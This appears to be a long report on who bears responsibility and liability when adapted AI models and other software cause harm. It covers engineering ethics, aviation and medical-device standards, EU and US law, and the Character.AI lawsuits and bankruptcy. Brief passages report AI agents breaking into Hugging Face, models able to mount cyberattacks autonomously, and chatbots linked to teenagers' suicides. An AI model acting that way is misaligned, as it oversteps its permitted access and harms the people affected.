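Engineers can accept a code of ethics in principle and still believe the hard parts apply to other people. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always saw preventing it as a job for someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

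One engineer compared the work to making machinery for a pipe manufacturer whose pipes ended up as gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, did not accept full responsibility for them, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client that deployed the service. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

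The interviewees thought that people had more control over a system's effects the closer they were to a particular use. On that view, the clinic's contractor has more control than the company that trained the model. But even the engineers closest to the users passed on some of the responsibility. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly found AI developers who were committed to preventing harm but left the main responsibility with users, though one developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

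The 1999 code requires engineers to accept full responsibility for "their own work". Nearly everyone Widder and Nafus interviewed could honestly claim to do that, because each defined their own work narrowly.

Ethics questionnaires did not solve the problem, partly because they often went to the wrong person. One engineer had to answer questions about secure data storage, which only the IT department understood. A researcher who talked to customers every day thought someone in that role should fill in the company's ethics assessment, but the company usually gave it to software engineers. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machines had produced the images.

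Direct contact with the people affected seems to have helped more. One engineer inspected training videos for a client that wanted to track garment workers, and saw the workers at their jobs from six in the morning until nine at night. The engineer's team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think this engineer may have been the only one who looked at the videos. They found some participants through existing contacts, and all but one of the participants were men, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews do suggest that someone at the contractor should listen to real calls.

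### Why medical ethics binds doctors

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles would not work as well for AI because its development lacks four things that medicine has.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI developers answer to employers and shareholders. Doctors have had centuries to work out what good practice is, and the profession rewrote its rules after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Review committees and professional boards apply broad principles to particular cases. A doctor who behaves badly can be sued for malpractice or lose the right to practise.

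Legal accountability is the easiest of these for a government to supply, since a law cannot create centuries of shared tradition. It may also matter most. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI first, but also argued that AI ethics should address companies as much as individuals, because employers limit what their developers can do. Aviation regulators have long taken this second approach, and do not require the people who program aircraft to hold a licence or belong to a profession with a shared ethic.

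### Software in aircraft

Most makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, an industry standard for how to develop the software and what evidence to keep. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, does not require it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows a company to show in some other way that its software meets the safety regulations, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full. EASA, the European regulator, has a similar policy in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), under which any alternative must be equally safe and have EASA's approval.

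The work begins with a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, which assigns the software a level based on the worst consequence of a failure. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that this level determines how rigorous development and testing must be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
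|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. The tests must include one pair that differs only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and another that differs only in the position of the lever. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

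The company normally agrees its plan with the regulator before it writes much code, and the regulator can inspect the work at several stages. The FAA authorises designated engineering representatives to audit projects on its behalf, and they do much of the inspection, as the consultancy ACS's *Who Has to Comply with DO-178C?* explains. They may be consultants or employees of the company whose work they check. The company receives the approval when the regulator is satisfied. The programmers don't need a licence, and the company can't avoid the rules by hiring different programmers.

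Certified airliner software has an excellent safety record, but nobody flies passengers with uncertified software, so it is hard to say how much of the record is due to DO-178C. Following the standard also doesn't make a bad design safe. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down if that sensor failed. The software apparently met its requirements, which were themselves dangerous. Congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for delegating too much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

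Since 2004, the FAA has also let the maker of a reusable component, such as an operating system, get much of its evidence accepted once and reuse it in later projects. The maker must tell each customer what it has shown and what the customer still has to do. The company that applies for approval of the aircraft or equipment remains responsible for the whole. A model developer could give its adapters similar information, although they could not trace a requirement to particular weights the way programmers trace one to lines of code.

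### Software in medical devices

For medical devices, too, the manufacturer holds the approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most moderate- and high-risk devices before anyone sells them. The manufacturer documents how it designed and tested the device, and FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Medical device manufacturers commonly follow IEC 62304, an international standard that sorts software into three classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or serious injury or death. The standard calls a ready-made component not developed for medical use "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer must specify what it needs the component to do and, for the riskier classes, check the supplier's list of known faults. If the clinic's assistant is a medical device, the foundation model inside it would probably count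 as such a component. The contractor might look for a list of the model's known faults and find only a model card with little information about safety.

Regulators have good reason to worry about reused and modified software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Its manufacturer had reused software from an older machine, on which hardware safety locks had concealed a similar fault. The FDA later examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), somebody had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

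A manufacturer must therefore consider whether each change needs a new submission. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. A firm might describe how it will retrain a model on new data, which tests the new version must pass and what it will do if that version fails. It can then make those changes without returning to the FDA each time. This could suit the contractor well, because firms tend to fine-tune more than once.

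The EU comes closer to making one person responsible. Under its 2017 device regulation, a manufacturer must have someone who ensures that the company checks devices properly before releasing them. That person needs either a relevant degree and a year's professional experience, or four years' experience, and the company must not penalise them for doing the job. Small firms can use an outside expert who is permanently available to them. The contractor's three developers would therefore need access to a qualified person, but would not need to be qualified themselves.

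### How software became reliable without proof

Most software, unlike that in aircraft and medical devices, became more reliable without a regulator. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare tried to explain why in a 1996 paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Hoare had helped found the study of mathematical proofs that programs are correct. Many researchers in that field had expected large programs to be dangerously unreliable without such proofs. Hoare conceded that this had not happened, and cited an estimate that software errors had caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths linked to computers.

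Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the ordinary methods of engineering. Companies managed and reviewed designs strictly and tested their products heavily. They fixed errors in products already in wide use, so the faults that troubled customers most tended to disappear. Programmers also over-engineered their software, for example by making it check for conditions that should never occur. Research on proofs had helped indirectly, by giving programmers better concepts and languages.

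Some of these methods suit adapted models better than others. Nobody can review weights the way a colleague reviews code, but a contractor can still test the assistant and add checks around it. Fixing errors in a product already in use depends on somebody reporting them, which is a particular problem for models with open weights.

Hoare was writing before most software was connected to the internet. An error that a customer would meet once in a century is fairly harmless until an attacker finds it and triggers it deliberately. Making software secure therefore took more than fixing the bugs that customers noticed.

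### Tools that prevent the mistake

Programmers using C and C++ must make sure that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A mistake can let an attacker take over the machine. Programmers had received warnings about such mistakes from teachers, employers and coding guidelines for decades, yet Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors had accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year for more than a decade.

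Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google began to write much of Android's new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. The old code became safer too, because programmers gradually found its faults and added fewer new ones.

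In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The exact ratio is unreliable because the Rust figure is based on one vulnerability, caught before release, in about five million lines. Google was also measuring its own project and making other security improvements at the time. Even so, the difference is far too large to attribute to more conscientious programmers.

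Some memory errors can be prevented without changing the programming language. In 2024 Google described how it had switched on automatic bounds checks, which stop many out-of-range reads and writes, across hundreds of millions of lines of existing C++. This took very little work from individual programmers. The checks slowed Google's services by only 0.3% on average and exposed more than 1,000 bugs.

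Safe defaults work on the same principle for the people who run software. In 2019 Microsoft began turning on basic protections, including a second login step, for new business customers of its cloud services. It reported in 2022 that organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer account compromises than its customers overall. The organisations with the defaults were newer and probably smaller than average, so the defaults may not explain the whole difference.

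Better interfaces also help, but only if people can use them. In a 2017 experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues, 256 Python developers wrote encryption code with one of five libraries. Simpler libraries led to more secure code, but poor documentation and missing examples reduced the benefit. In about a fifth of the solutions that worked, the developer wrongly believed the code was secure. A developer who makes this mistake could follow a code of ethics and still expose people's data.

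Telling programmers what to do sometimes works. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to build a registration system that stored passwords, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. Several students in that half did so, but none of the others did. A specific instruction about the task evidently works better than a general duty to protect the public, although somebody has to know enough to give it.

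Many such instructions now go to AI agents that write code. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files of standing instructions for these agents and found statements related to ethical principles in 39.4% of them. Rules about accountability mostly told the agent to stop and wait for a person's approval. These rules are more concrete than anything in the ACM code, but the counts don't measure how often the agents followed them. The rules mostly concerned the developers rather than the people who would use the software.

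### Secure by design in the United States

In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in several other countries urged software vendors to make their products "secure by design". They wanted vendors to take responsibility for their customers' security, for example by abolishing default passwords and including security features at no extra charge. Previously, most of this burden had fallen on customers, such as clinics, even though they could not fix the vendors' code.

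CISA followed this with a voluntary pledge in May 2024. The 68 companies that signed at the launch promised to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing whole classes of vulnerability. More than 250 companies had signed by the end of 2024. The pledge was not legally binding, and companies could choose how to show their progress, so it is difficult to tell how much they did because of the pledge.

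The government had more leverage as a customer. From 2022, White House policy required federal agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version that would have made vendors supply evidence. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the attestation policy itself, calling it burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for. The two officials who had led CISA's campaign left the agency in 2025.

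Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, makers of new internet-connected devices have had to give the FDA a plan for fixing vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, made similar duties compulsory for most hardware and software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

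The reporting rules came first and have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month later. The rules also cover products that were already on the market. Three months of reports is too little to judge whether reporting has made software safer.

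| Party | Main duties under the act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, updates, reporting and responsibility for components | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and supplies it | The manufacturer's duties for the modified part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security | The same |
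| Open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation with the authorities and some reporting | None |
| Volunteer who contributes to somebody else's open-source project | None | None |

Most products contain other people's code, and the act sets rules for using it. In December 2021, security teams around the world had to fix a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that volunteers maintained and many commercial products contained. Under the act, a company that sells a product must take due care in choosing such components, even when they are free, and must list at least the main ones. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainers, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it writes with them.

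Open-source stewards are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The drafters added this category after open-source groups objected that earlier versions of the law could treat them as manufacturers. The compromise seems fair because a foundation earns nothing from each copy and cannot know where all the copies are. A company that publishes free software as part of its business can still be a manufacturer.

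Under the act, as under the AI Act, a modifier takes over the maker's duties if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose. Unlike the EU's guidelines on fine-tuning, the act has no computing threshold, so even a very small edit can qualify. It is less clear how the act applies to downloaded weights, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses.

The act would probably not apply to the clinic's assistant in any case. It excludes products that the EU's medical device rules cover and generally leaves out services that run only on the supplier's own computers. It also concerns security against attackers, not the quality of medical advice.

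## Who pays when software or an adapted model causes harm?

For decades, customers mostly bore the losses when software failed, because sellers excluded nearly all liability in their contracts and American judges usually refused to hold programmers to the standards of a profession. People with physical injuries had stronger claims, particularly when the faulty software was inside a machine. The EU is now extending strict liability to most software, so the maker of a defective product owes compensation for harm even if nobody was careless. The man whom the clinic's assistant told to wait until Thursday could sue the contractor without proving that it was careless. He might still collect very little, because the contractor is a three-person company that writes booking software.

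### Why customers seldom recovered their losses

A business could sue for breach of contract when software it had bought failed, but the seller had usually written the contract. In 1993 M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for a Seattle hospital project. A bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent some other customers a corrected version. But its licence limited compensation to the price of the software, and in 2000 the Washington State Supreme Court enforced that limit.

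A customer can sometimes get around the contract by suing for negligence, or carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse such claims when a defective product has cost its buyer only money. They reason that businesses can divide financial risks between them when they agree on a price. That reasoning is fair for a large construction company that could have checked its bid by hand, but less convincing for a small clinic that has to accept a software company's standard terms. Most software failures cost money without injuring anyone, so the rule eliminates most potential claims.

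Professionals are a partial exception, because many states let clients sue accountants or architects for purely financial losses. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a New Jersey manufacturer tried to extend this exception to computing. NCR had sold it a computer with programs for six tasks, such as payroll and inventory, and most of them never worked properly. The federal judge found that NCR had broken its contractual promises but declined to recognise a new civil wrong of "computer malpractice". He reasoned that work does not automatically carry greater liability because it is complex and important. Chatlos eventually won about $202,000, the difference in value between the system NCR had promised and the one it delivered. An appeals court upheld the contract clause that excluded its other business losses.

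A few courts disagreed. In 1986 an Indiana appeals court compared a firm that wrote custom accounting software to a lawyer or doctor, and held it to the skill it had claimed. In 1989 a federal appeals court approved a professional standard of care when it upheld a verdict against Ernst & Whinney, an accounting firm that had helped a client choose a computer system. But Ernst & Whinney had guidelines, based on the accounting profession's own rules for consultants, that showed what careful work involved. Programmers had no comparable guidelines, and most later courts followed *Chatlos*.

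Strict liability was no easier to use, because it applies only to products and many courts doubted that software was one. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested that software might be different but did not have to decide. In 2020 another appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law. The problem mostly did not arise for software inside a car or medical device, because the car or device was plainly a product.

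### Two injury cases

The lawsuits over the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that overdosed six patients, show how a claim about such a device could proceed. The first victim, a woman in Georgia, sued her hospital and the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), in October 1985, four months after the machine burned her. AECL did not believe its machine could have caused her burns. Four more patients received overdoses after she sued.

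Two of them were men at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested that the first man had received an electric shock. After the second overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could produce the fault on demand. It happened when the operator selected the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds.

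Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account of the accidents in 1993, found that a single programmer had written the software and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, none of the AECL employees who testified knew anything about that programmer's education or experience. The suits settled out of court, so no judge ruled on whether the programming had been negligent, and later victims had no precedent to rely on.

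Evidence like Hager's would be hard to get for an adapted model. Language models' output is usually partly random, so if the heart patient's lawyer repeated the patient's call to the assistant, the advice might be different. The case could depend on whether the contractor had kept logs.

Some later claims did reach a jury. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million over a Camry that had accelerated out of control, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. The plaintiffs' software expert, who had spent more than a year studying Toyota's source code under tight security, described faults that could have caused the crash, but few injured people can afford that much expert work.

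### Why judges had no standard to apply

In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, an American law professor, tries to explain the courts' reluctance. To decide whether a programmer was negligent, a court has to know what a reasonable programmer would have done. But complex software always contains bugs, and experts disagree about which methods prevent them. A court therefore cannot easily tell a careless mistake from one that a careful programmer would also have made.

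Choi thinks this is a reason to treat programmers as professionals. Malpractice law is suited to occupations such as medicine, in which good practitioners disagree and some patients die whatever the doctor does. A court decides whether a practitioner did what competent colleagues would accept, so it does not have to identify a single correct method. Programmers would pass that test for most ordinary bugs. A contractor that connected an assistant to a clinic's telephone without testing it on a single emergency call might fail it, although fine-tuners have had little time to develop customs that a court could apply.

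In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi reached a different conclusion about the people who build AI models. Choi argued that society could tolerate holding them strictly liable until experts agreed on what careful work involved, because it did not yet depend on AI as it did on ordinary software. That premise is weaker now because many more people use AI at work.

The usual reply is that liability would have slowed the spread of useful software. This is plausible for financial losses. A bug can reach every customer at once, and the losses depend on the size of the customers' businesses, not the price of the program. If Timberline had owed compensation for every bad bid, it would have had to charge much more, and few volunteers would publish free software on those terms. The argument is weaker for physical injuries. Makers of cars and medical devices have faced product liability for decades and have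 kept adding software, though perhaps more slowly as a result.

American lawmakers have mostly left liability for harm caused by software to contracts. In 2023 the White House proposed a law to stop vendors from disclaiming all liability for insecure software, with protection for vendors that followed good practices. Congress did not pass such a law.

### Software becomes a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software of all kinds as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them. Under the new directive, no contract can limit what an injured person may claim, and no national law can cap the total.

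A directive takes effect through national laws. EU countries had until 9 December to pass theirs, and some will be late. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) by Januschewsky, an Austrian software developer. Austria had only a ministry's draft as of 4 December. An injured Austrian generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts would apply existing Austrian law, interpreting it as closely to the directive as its wording allows, and the victim might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

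### The clinic's assistant under the directive

Suppose the contractor delivers the assistant in January 2027, in a country that has passed its law. The man who had the heart attack could have claims against several parties.

| Party | Could the man claim from it? | Its most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes, as the assistant's manufacturer, even if the defect was in the model it used | That nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available |
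| Clinic | Probably, if it had the assistant designed or put its own name on it | That it provides medical care, which is a service |
| Upstream developer | Yes, if its model was defective and made the assistant defective | That the contractor's design caused the defect |
| Hobbyist who published a version in between | No, if this was outside any commercial activity | None needed |
| Host | Only if the man cannot identify a liable firm in the EU and the host does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Naming the contractor |

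Liability is joint and several, so the man can demand the full amount from any liable party, and it would make sense to start with the richest. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the others under national law.

The upstream developer has a good chance of avoiding liability if its model was sound and the contractor's transcripts introduced the defect. It may also avoid liability if it never offered the model for triage, because a court judges a product's safety partly by its intended purpose and foreseeable use. A developer that publishes open weights can argue that the defect arose after release. This argument is harder for a developer that runs an API, because it can still update the model, and the directive does not allow a manufacturer this defence when the defect lies in software still under its control.

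A company that releases a model for free is not automatically exempt. The exemption covers free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and under the directive a company can supply a product commercially even if it charges nothing. A court would have to decide whether Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen in the course of its business. Alibaba probably does, since it also sells cloud services.

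The man would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A recorded warning that the assistant is not a doctor would not make an otherwise defective assistant safe. If the man presents a plausible case, the court can order the contractor to hand over relevant evidence, such as call logs and test results. If the contractor refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

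If the man shows that a defect or a causal link is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because the technology is so complex, the court must also presume it. He does not have to explain how the model works. He could still lose on causation. His doctors would have to say whether an appointment on Monday would have prevented a heart attack on Tuesday, and the presumptions about AI won't help him if the medical evidence suggests that it probably wouldn't have.

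A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. However, the AI Act's rules for emergency triage do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A caller injured before then would need to point to another rule, such as one for medical devices.

The contractor could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the assistant. This defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the contractor knew. Researchers published evidence in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the defence looks weak for that kind of failure. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, reports that manufacturers cannot use it for software under their control. That seems to be a misreading, because Article 11 applies this restriction to a different defence, that the defect arose later. Countries may, however,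 remove the defence about undiscoverable defects for particular kinds of product.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. The man could recover lost wages because they result from his injury, but a job applicant whom an adapted model wrongly rejected could not. The clinic could not recover its lost bookings either, since only natural persons can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear any losses that its AI agent causes, and the directive would not help those customers.

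An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the responsible party. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Does fine-tuning make a new product?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not mention fine-tuning. It relies on product-safety rules to say which changes are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

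- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The Commission's one-third rule for fine-tuners is probably not a threshold of this kind, because it comes from non-binding guidelines on who has the AI Act's duties for models. If courts agree, the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning will not matter. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to increase the risk, but the original developer may have been able to foresee this. A thorough risk assessment by that developer could therefore make the fine-tuner less likely to count as the manufacturer, which seems backwards.

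The meaning of "control" is also uncertain. A manufacturer's control includes modifications it authorises or consents to. A company that sells fine-tuning through its API clearly authorises its customers' modifications, so it might remain responsible for the results. An open-source licence also gives permission, but it would be strange to hold Alibaba responsible for every Qwen derivative on Hugging Face. Courts may well require more involvement than granting a general licence.

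This hardly matters to the contractor, since it is already the assistant's manufacturer. It matters more to a company that sells fine-tuned models, or to a clinic whose own staff retrain the assistant on last year's calls. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for claims.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for someone who replaces an electric bicycle's battery if the brakes then fail. A fine-tuner who updates every weight in a model cannot point to an unaffected part. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but still alters the behaviour of the whole model. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model produced the same harmful output, but they could run that test only if they had kept the original.

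### The AI Liability Directive

People whose losses fall outside the product rules must claim under ordinary national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's failure to follow the rules had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

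The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

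If an AI product injures somebody as an exploding charger would, the new product directive already makes the manufacturer pay. The AI Act mostly aims to prevent harm and fine companies, and fines do not compensate victims. This leaves a gap for other kinds of loss and for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The product directive would not help Hugging Face, because it does not compensate companies or make a manufacturer liable for something it never placed on the market or put into service.

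Van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member who argues for a new European approach. The interview also covered the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the supply chain. At the time of the debate, the Commission had not made a new proposal.

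### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, the most important test so far began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had had long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The founders had left Google before starting the company and returned shortly before the suit in a $2.7 billion deal.

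In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaint was about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, and not about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept this argument at that early stage.

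The claim against Google most closely resembles one against an upstream developer. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI's models and helped integrate it, which would make Google liable as the maker of a component. Conway allowed this claim to proceed too. American law generally doesn't hold the supplier of a sound component liable unless it substantially helped integrate the component into a defective product. A company that only sells API access to the clinic's contractor could argue that it had no part in the assistant's design, but that would be harder if its engineers had helped with the fine-tuning.

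Conway ruled only that the claims were strong enough to proceed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character Technologies settled several of the families' suits in 2026. No jury considered Garcia's evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The case also wasn't about adaptation, because Character Technologies had trained its own models when Setzer used the app. The company later moved towards adapting other companies' models. Its chief executive told the bankruptcy court that it had saved money by further training open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

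Other families have sued upstream developers directly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for selling a defective product. In its answer, OpenAI said Raine had broken its terms of use. In suits like this one, the same company trained the model and runs the product, so a court does not have to divide responsibility between a developer and an adapter.

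Some lawmakers have tried to divide liability in advance. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as its developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers published certain information about their models. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027. Since January 2026, a narrower California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

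### When the defendant runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, but in 2025 it spent about $10 million a month on computing alone, and by August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. The company said that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits destroy AI companies, and is more useful as an example of what a claim is worth once a company has failed for other reasons.

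In December the company chose a buyer that bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for its app and models. Disney will pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, according to the announcement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would raise about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owed when it filed for bankruptcy.

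Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. An injured person with an unpaid claim usually ranks with the ordinary creditors and may get only a fraction of it, unless insurance covers the rest. Someone who buys the business in a bankruptcy sale often takes it free of old claims. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the company would treat the lawsuits against it. Private suits and state investigations were continuing in December.

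Character Technologies had far more money than the contractor, having raised $150 million in a single funding round in 2023. A three-person software firm might own some laptops and have a few months' income in the bank, so a court award for a serious heart attack could easily exceed everything it has. The EU's new rules do not require manufacturers to carry insurance, and they allow but do not require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. The heart patient's best hope may therefore be to show that the clinic or the upstream developer is also liable.

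### What the contractor has already signed

The contractor could try to recover some of the cost from the upstream developer, but it has probably agreed to terms that limit how much it can recover. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms capped its total liability to a customer at what the customer had paid it in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's commercial terms had a similar limit. Suppose the contractor pays the developer €500 a month for the assistant's calls and a court awards the man €300,000. If the limit holds under national law, the contractor can recover at most €6,000. The limit does not bind the man, who never agreed to it and can still sue the developer himself.

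Both companies promised to indemnify business customers, meaning to cover the cost of certain third-party claims, mainly those about copyright and other intellectual property. Neither offered a general indemnity for injuries caused by bad advice. OpenAI's promise about its models' output also had exceptions, such as when a customer had switched off safety features or had combined the output with other companies' products, which integrators do almost by definition.

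In return, OpenAI's terms required the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the customer's own application or from a breach of OpenAI's policies. If the man sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI might therefore claim the money from the contractor. The EU directive gives small software firms some protection, but not in this situation. It confirms that a small company that makes a software component can have its customer waive any right to recover compensation from the company. The clinic could grant the contractor such a waiver if the assistant were a component of the clinic's own product, but it would not have to.

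Open models come with even less protection. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences provide the material "as is", with no warranty. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who offers customers a warranty is solely responsible for it and must indemnify the original contributors against any resulting claims. Meta's Llama licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

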